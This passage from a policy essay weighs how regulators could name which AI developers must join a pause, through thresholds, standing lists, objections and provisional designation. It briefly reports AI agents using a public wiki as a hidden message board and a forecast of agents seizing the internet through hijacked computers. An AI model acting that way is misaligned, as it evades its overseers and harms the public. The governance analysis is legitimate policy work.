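C provides the better argument for discretion. It used less computation than E, so a computation threshold cannot include C without also including E. The law could add a capability test, but somebody would have to choose the test, run it and replace it when it became too easy. If officials do this, they are already exercising much of the discretion that critics of naming want to avoid.

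Discretionary designations can also go out of date if officials stop making them. FSOC's designations committee did not meet for more than four years, and the Commission has not publicly designated any AI model by decision since it gained the power in August 2025. A fixed threshold continued to apply throughout that time. This favours keeping a numerical threshold for the obvious cases, even if an authority can add others.

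### Can the regulator see what a model can do?

An authority can only name C and D sensibly if it can find out what their models can do. In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model, and the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the request to state the fines for refusing. Under the July 2026 regulation, this access may include the model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs so that the company cannot see what the testers do. Outside experts who run tests for the Commission must be independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months.

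EU officials have started to test models too. In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The premise is therefore plausible for A and B, whose models are widely known.

For the others, officials depend much more on what companies tell them. They can demand access to D's model only if they know it exists. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but even a well-known developer has some control over when officials learn of a problem. Cornelißen describes OpenAI's report to the Commission about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

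The procedure also depends on A's report. If only A has to stop when it reports a crossed threshold, A has a reason to delay the test or interpret the result in its own favor. If the rule bound its rivals too, A would lose less by reporting honestly. But A might also report early if it is ahead and wants to keep its rivals from catching up, so the regulator would need to repeat A's test before acting on the report.

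The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would help with both problems. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and could report incidents themselves, so a regulator could learn of a dangerous result at B without waiting for B to report it. But evaluators can only work at companies that somebody has already identified, so they would not find C.

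Access does not settle every dispute about which firms to name, either. FSOC had detailed information about the insurers it designated, and its own insurance expert still disagreed with the majority about what would happen in a crisis. Officials could give every rival the test that A's model failed, which would at least hold them all to the same standard. C might reply that the test was designed for A's model and gave misleading results for its own. E would correctly say that its score was far below A's, but officials would have to check whether better tools or more time would raise it.

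### Do objections correct mistakes?

Supporters of discretion can accept that officials will sometimes be wrong, as long as companies have a good way to object. One encouraging sign is that the Commission left 12 services off the gatekeeper list after hearing from their owners, even though each had met the thresholds.

Corrections after designation have been much slower. Designation lasted 15 months for MetLife and about 13 for Facebook Marketplace, so the 90-day pause would have ended long before either correction. A late judgment could still bring compensation or improve the procedure for the next company, but E would already have lost months of work.

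Objections also do little to correct wrongful omissions under existing regimes, because an omitted company has no reason to complain. But a pause would give B a strong reason to report C and D to the regulator, since they could catch up or move ahead while B is paused. Opera's case over Microsoft Edge shows that a court may let a competitor challenge the decision to leave a firm off the list, although Opera lost. B might also accuse a harmless rival to slow it down, so the regulator should treat such reports as a reason to test a model, not as proof.

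The most serious objection is that regulators may choose firms for political reasons. FSOC's approach changed with the administration, and critics suspected that an earlier dispute with the government influenced the action against Anthropic. The EU could face similar suspicion from abroad. Von der Leyen said in her September speech that Europe can benefit from frontier technology without developing it, according to Soares and Jahangir. If most frontier developers are American or Chinese, the Commission will mainly be naming foreign companies, and their governments may call this protectionism.

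Requiring a large majority, as FSOC does, makes it harder to punish a company for political reasons but easier to protect one, since a few members can block a designation. The bank rules guard better against national bias because an authority needs stronger evidence to favour its own bank or burden a foreign one. A regulator of AI developers could adopt the same rule and publish the reasons for each decision, including decisions not to designate a company that others had reported.

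Numerical rules still involve some politics, because somebody has to choose the numbers. Large US banks have argued over the formula for their own surcharges, and AI developers would argue over how to define computation. But a formula applies to every company in the same position, so favouring one company usually means favouring others too.

Delay is a separate problem, and its seriousness depends on how fast the danger is growing. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, the gatekeeper procedure would begin to bind rivals at about the time the danger arrived. FSOC's ordinary procedure could finish sooner, but only if FSOC had already gathered the kind of evidence that took it 17 months to collect in MetLife's case.

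### A standing list or names after the event

The regulator could do much of this work before any developer crosses a threshold. It could keep a standing list of developers, hear their objections, and write the rules for a pause, which would apply to listed companies when it announced one. The UK's first critical suppliers were announced on a Friday, and their duties began the following Monday because the regulators had already written the rules. With a standing list, A's report on Monday 1 March could lead to a pause for B that week.

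A standing list goes out of date between updates. If the regulator revises it once a year, a new developer that reaches the frontier can stay off it for up to 12 months, and for six months on average if such developers arrive evenly through the year. With an update every three months, the average falls to about six weeks, which is still half the length of the pause. C might be missing from the list because it released its model after the last update.

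A regulator that names firms after the event can match the list to the danger. A's threshold concerns automated research, so D, which uses its model only for that, is one of the most important companies to bind. If A had reported a model that could manipulate people on a large scale, E's 60 million users would matter much more. A general list of frontier developers would bind the same firms in both cases.

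Naming firms after the event can be fast. In the American restrictions of June 2026, the limited release of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The restrictions also show the drawback of this approach, since officials published neither a standard for comparing rivals nor their reasons for leaving others alone.

Combining the two seems best. The regulator would keep a standing list of many companies that might one day have to pause. Being listed would bring few duties beyond supplying information, so wrongly including a company would do little harm, and the list could include both C and E. Officials could settle in advance the questions that take time to answer, such as who owns E, how much computation C used and whether D has an unreleased model. After A's report, the regulator would give the relevant test to every listed company and bind those whose models came close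 to A's.

A company might not bother to contest a harmless listing, then discover during an emergency that the regulator's facts are wrong. It should therefore be able to raise new evidence when a pause begins, but not arguments it could have made a year earlier. The EU similarly requires gatekeepers to put their rebuttal evidence in the notification.

A published list that names D's secret model also reveals D's plans to competitors. But if D's entry is confidential, B cannot see whether the regulator has overlooked D. The regulator could publish company names and keep model details confidential, so that outsiders could notice a missing company without learning what it was building.

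### Naming first and hearing later

Some rivals will not be on any list, or their test results will be disputed. The regulator can hear them before binding them, or designate them provisionally, which takes effect at once but needs confirmation after a hearing. FSOC's emergency power is the closest existing model for provisional designation. If everyone took the full time allowed under that power, a company bound on day 0 would get a final decision by day 56.

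Suppose that a faster procedure requires a decision within 21 days, while hearing a company first would take the 60 days of FSOC's ordinary procedure. Let p be the chance that the company really belongs under the pause, H the harm from each day that a dangerous developer goes free, and K the cost of each day that a harmless one has to stop. If the hearing reaches the right answer, provisional designation is better when

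p × 60 × H > (1 − p) × 21 × K.

If officials think there is a 70% chance that C belongs under the pause, they should name it provisionally if H is at least about 0.15 times K. If the chance for E is 5%, they should wait for a hearing unless H is at least nearly seven times K. These thresholds depend heavily on how long the hearing after a provisional naming takes. If it took 180 days instead of 21, H would have to be at least 57 times K to justify naming E at once.

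These figures are guesses, and officials who have just heard alarming news from A may overestimate both p and H. A law can limit the damage by making a provisional designation lapse if the authority misses its deadline. A company could then gain by stalling, such as by handing over its model late, so any delay it causes should extend the deadline. Under ARI's proposal for a 72-hour emergency order, a judge decides on the extension, which is a stronger safeguard than a second decision by the same officials.

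Three weeks may also be too short to test a model thoroughly. The question at the hearing would then have to be whether there is enough evidence to continue the pause, with a final judgement about the model's abilities left until later. In the meantime, C could ask for a lighter measure, such as continuing its smaller experiments while evaluators watch.

Provisional designation also gives officials bargaining power. Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to conditions that covered future models, and a company losing money every day will accept terms that it would refuse in court. A law could bar the authority from demanding anything unrelated to the danger it has identified. It could also require new evidence before the authority provisionally designates the same company again, so that officials couldn't keep C paused indefinitely with repeated three-week orders.
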